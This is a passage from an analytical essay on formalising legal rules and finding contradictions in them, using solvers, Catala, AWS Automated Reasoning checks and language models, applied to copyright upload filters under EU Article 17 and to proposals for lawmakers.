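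The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky encoded both readings of the clause and used a solver to search for families who would get different amounts. In Catala, she had to choose a priority before the program could run. The solver is therefore better for finding the conflict, and Catala for recording the decision. Tax regulations have since adopted the reading that adds the spouses' separate limits together.

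Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a solver-based tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which companies use to check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Language models translate the policy and the answer into logic, and a solver then tests whether the answer follows from the policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another says nobody is eligible in their first six months. For a full-time employee with three months' service, the checker returns "impossible", and a quality report lists the two rules as conflicting.

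AWS recommends merging the conflicting rules into one, under which full-time employees with more than six months' service are eligible. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the rule that newer employees are not eligible. A company that repairs its policy this way should add whether newer employees are eligible and who decided that the waiting period should take precedence, since the merged rule includes neither.

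The product's measured accuracy shows why rates of wrongful approval and wrongful rejection should be reported together. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, reports that in a test at the strictest setting, the checker approved only 1.8% of invalid answers, but also only 14.9% of valid ones. Its "soundness" was 99.4%, which means that wrongful approvals made up 0.6% of all its decisions. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

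Amazon's strict setting may be the right choice for an airline that fears promising refunds it does not owe. An and colleagues state that they put avoiding false approvals first, and they report both kinds of error. A buyer who reads only the announcement would not learn about the other 85% of valid answers. These figures also measure how well the product checks answers, so they do not show how well it finds contradictory rules.

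The solver can reason only about facts that the policy has variables for. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker may find the claim valid, though it will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate. Similarly, if a copyright policy has no variable for "licensed", the solver cannot take a license into account.

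*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a related method that translates written instructions for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access rules, and rejects sets of rules that can never be satisfied. The copyright duties would pass this check because they clash only for some uploads, so a company would need to run it separately for each situation it is worried about.

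Language models can also search a legal text for contradictions directly, which is quick and needs no encoding, but the results so far are poor. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) had models search ten privacy policies with several prompts. The models reported 120 contradictions, of which 18 were real. None of the 18 turned up under every combination of model and prompt. An older program, PolicyLint, reported five contradictions in the same policies, and a second program that filters out PolicyLint's false alarms rejected all five. The models found real contradictions that the older tools missed, but they also raised about six false alarms for each real one.

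GPT-4o found the known inconsistency in the tax clause with only one of three prompting strategies. A program in the logic language Prolog found it every time, but Yadamsuren and colleagues had already written both readings into the program, so it could confirm a suspected ambiguity but not discover a new one. To measure what a search misses, a tester needs documents whose contradictions are known in advance. *LegalWiz* (2025) generates legal documents with planted contradictions for this purpose, and a company could plant a few in a copy of its own policy.

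| Method | What happens when two conflicting rules have no ranking | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic | The logic reaches no conclusion | When models wrote the rules, precision of up to 81% and recall of up to 69% |
| Catala | The programmer has to choose before the program runs | Matched an official benefits simulator on the test cases, with no error rate |
| Automated Reasoning checks | The checker returns "impossible" and lists the rules | Approved 14.9% of valid answers and 1.8% of the others |
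| Search by language model | The model may or may not report it | 18 of 120 reported contradictions were real |

The four figures measure different tasks, so comparing them does not show which method is best. For a copyright filter, it would be sensible to have a language model suggest possible clashes, a solver confirm them, and a lawyer decide each one. The company can then write the decisions in defeasible logic or Catala, where an unranked pair of rules is hard to overlook.

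A company could skip the encoding and let a language model apply the written table to each upload. The table contains exceptions to exceptions. For example, the site blocks matches unless they are short extracts, but it holds even short extracts of earmarked live events. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with this structure. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and it got the other seven wrong in all ten repeated attempts. A prompt that warned it about the problem cut its accuracy from about 90% to 65%.

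By April, the same model, under the same name, got 67 of the 68 right. Simpson and colleagues sell a competing rule engine, whose perfect score means little because the benchmark took its correct answers from the same formal rules. The unannounced change in the model matters more for a compliance system. A platform that tests its model only when the supplier announces a new version could miss such a change, so it should rerun the three uploads, and many more like them, every week.

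### Objections to declaring the trade-off

A company's lawyers will probably object first that the specification is an admission. The table records that some lawful uploads will stay blocked, and paragraph 7 of Article 17 requires a result. A claimant could show a judge the page and argue that the site knowingly breached the duty.

The specification should help the company show that it met the duty to block, because a best-efforts obligation depends on what the company did, and the specification records that. It does less harm than it might seem to under the duty to keep lawful uploads available, because a blocked lawful upload is evidence of a breach whether or not the company predicted it. The prediction could still increase a penalty by showing intent.

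Keeping quiet also has risks. Reuters reported from internal documents that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems predicted at least a 95% chance of fraud, and Meta was left to reply that the documents gave a selective view. For the largest platforms, a poor risk assessment can also be a breach in itself, as in the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok. A small site has no duty to assess such risks and little chance of an audit, so the lawyers' advice to keep quiet may be right for that site, and only a change in the law would alter it.

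Another objection is that legislators sometimes leave a conflict vague because they could not otherwise agree, so a company that fills the gap with numbers might be deciding a question that parliament chose to leave open. The objection has some merit, because vague wording such as "best efforts" lets a court expect more of a rich platform than of a small one, and more each year as tools improve.

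Vague wording does not keep the question open for long, because every filter has a threshold from its first day. Writing the threshold down gives courts and legislators something definite to overrule, without giving the company more power than it already had. This is much as the tax regulations settled "whichever is applicable" without reopening the statute. The danger is that one large company's numbers become everyone's standard through habit. The Advocate General in *Poland* wanted public supervision of such parameters for a similar reason.

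Some lawyers will say that terms such as parody cannot be encoded, and the evidence supports them. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act, starting with the exceptions for parody, criticism, research and news. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common vocabulary, between 26% and 53% of their rules matched in meaning, though they were encoding different sections by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

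"Rules as code" is the movement to publish laws as software. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report that people once saw this work as literal translation, but that recent research questions this view. An encoding is always somebody's interpretation, and a wrong one can do great harm. Legal errors in Australia's automated welfare system, known as robodebt, led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. The settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion.

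The copyright specification states what the site does when it cannot tell whether a video is a parody, without defining parody itself. The site goes by the length of the match and whether the uploader added anything. Those are proxies, and the monthly sample shows how often they fail. Somebody still has to judge whether each sampled video is a parody, and lawyers will disagree about some of them, so the specification requires the site to publish the number of disagreements instead of classifying every video as parody or not.

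The last objection is that published thresholds invite evasion. If pirates know that the site immediately publishes extracts of less than half a film, they can upload a whole film in three pieces, with a few seconds of their own material in each. The concern is reasonable, although German law already publishes its limits in a statute, so secrecy is not the only workable policy.

The site can publish the table and the error limits while giving the exact technical settings only to auditors. For instance, users need to know that "nearly" whole copies count as whole, but they do not need the percentage. The site can also add together all the extracts of one film that an account uploads, which would prevent the simplest evasion, uploading the film in pieces. More elaborate evasion would raise the rate of misses in the monthly sample. If that rate passed the limit, the site would have to tell the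 regulator and probably tighten row C. Secrecy also harms honest users, who cannot stay within a limit they do not know.

### What lawmakers could add

The most useful addition would be a stated order of priority. Article 17 could require a service to publish an upload when it cannot tell whether the upload is lawful, unless the upload is a whole copy of an identified work. One such sentence would settle rows A and C of the table by statute, so services would no longer have to rely on an Advocate General's opinion.

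A ranking changes a company's conduct only if ignoring it has consequences for the company. Nobre found that six countries (Austria, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Germany and Sweden) have sanctions or enforcement measures for platforms that misuse the system of cooperation with rightholders. Only Finland, Germany and Lithuania have them for rightholders who misuse it. Germany, Hungary and Sweden also let users or their organisations seek collective redress when a platform repeatedly blocks lawful content, which makes wrongful blocks more expensive for the platform even when no single user would bother to sue.

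Lawmakers could also set limits on misses and wrongful blocks together, since a limit on only one pushes sites to make more of the other error. Both limits have to be achievable at once, and lawmakers can check this before they vote by using the formula from the section on testing. Suppose a parliament proposed that sites wrongly block no more than 0.1% of lawful uploads and miss no more than 5% of infringing ones. Meeting both duties would take a classifier with a d′ of about 4.7, which is better than any in the earlier examples. Since tools improve, the limits should have a review date.

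The law could protect operators who report a conflict. An operator would show the regulator which duties clash, in which situations, and what the best available system can achieve, and would propose which duty should yield. The regulator would have a fixed time to answer, perhaps the 14 weeks that privacy regulators have for a similar consultation under the GDPR. Until it answered, it could not fine the operator for shortfalls within the limits the operator had reported.

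Such protection would need conditions, because companies would be tempted to report every expensive duty as impossible. It should cover only conflicts the operator can demonstrate with test results, and it should end if either error rate exceeds the limit the operator declared or if the operator conceals cases from the log. It should not stop users from getting a lawful video restored, or rightholders from getting an infringing one removed. Britain's Online Safety Act already protects services that follow the regulator's codes, but it does so however many lawful posts they remove.
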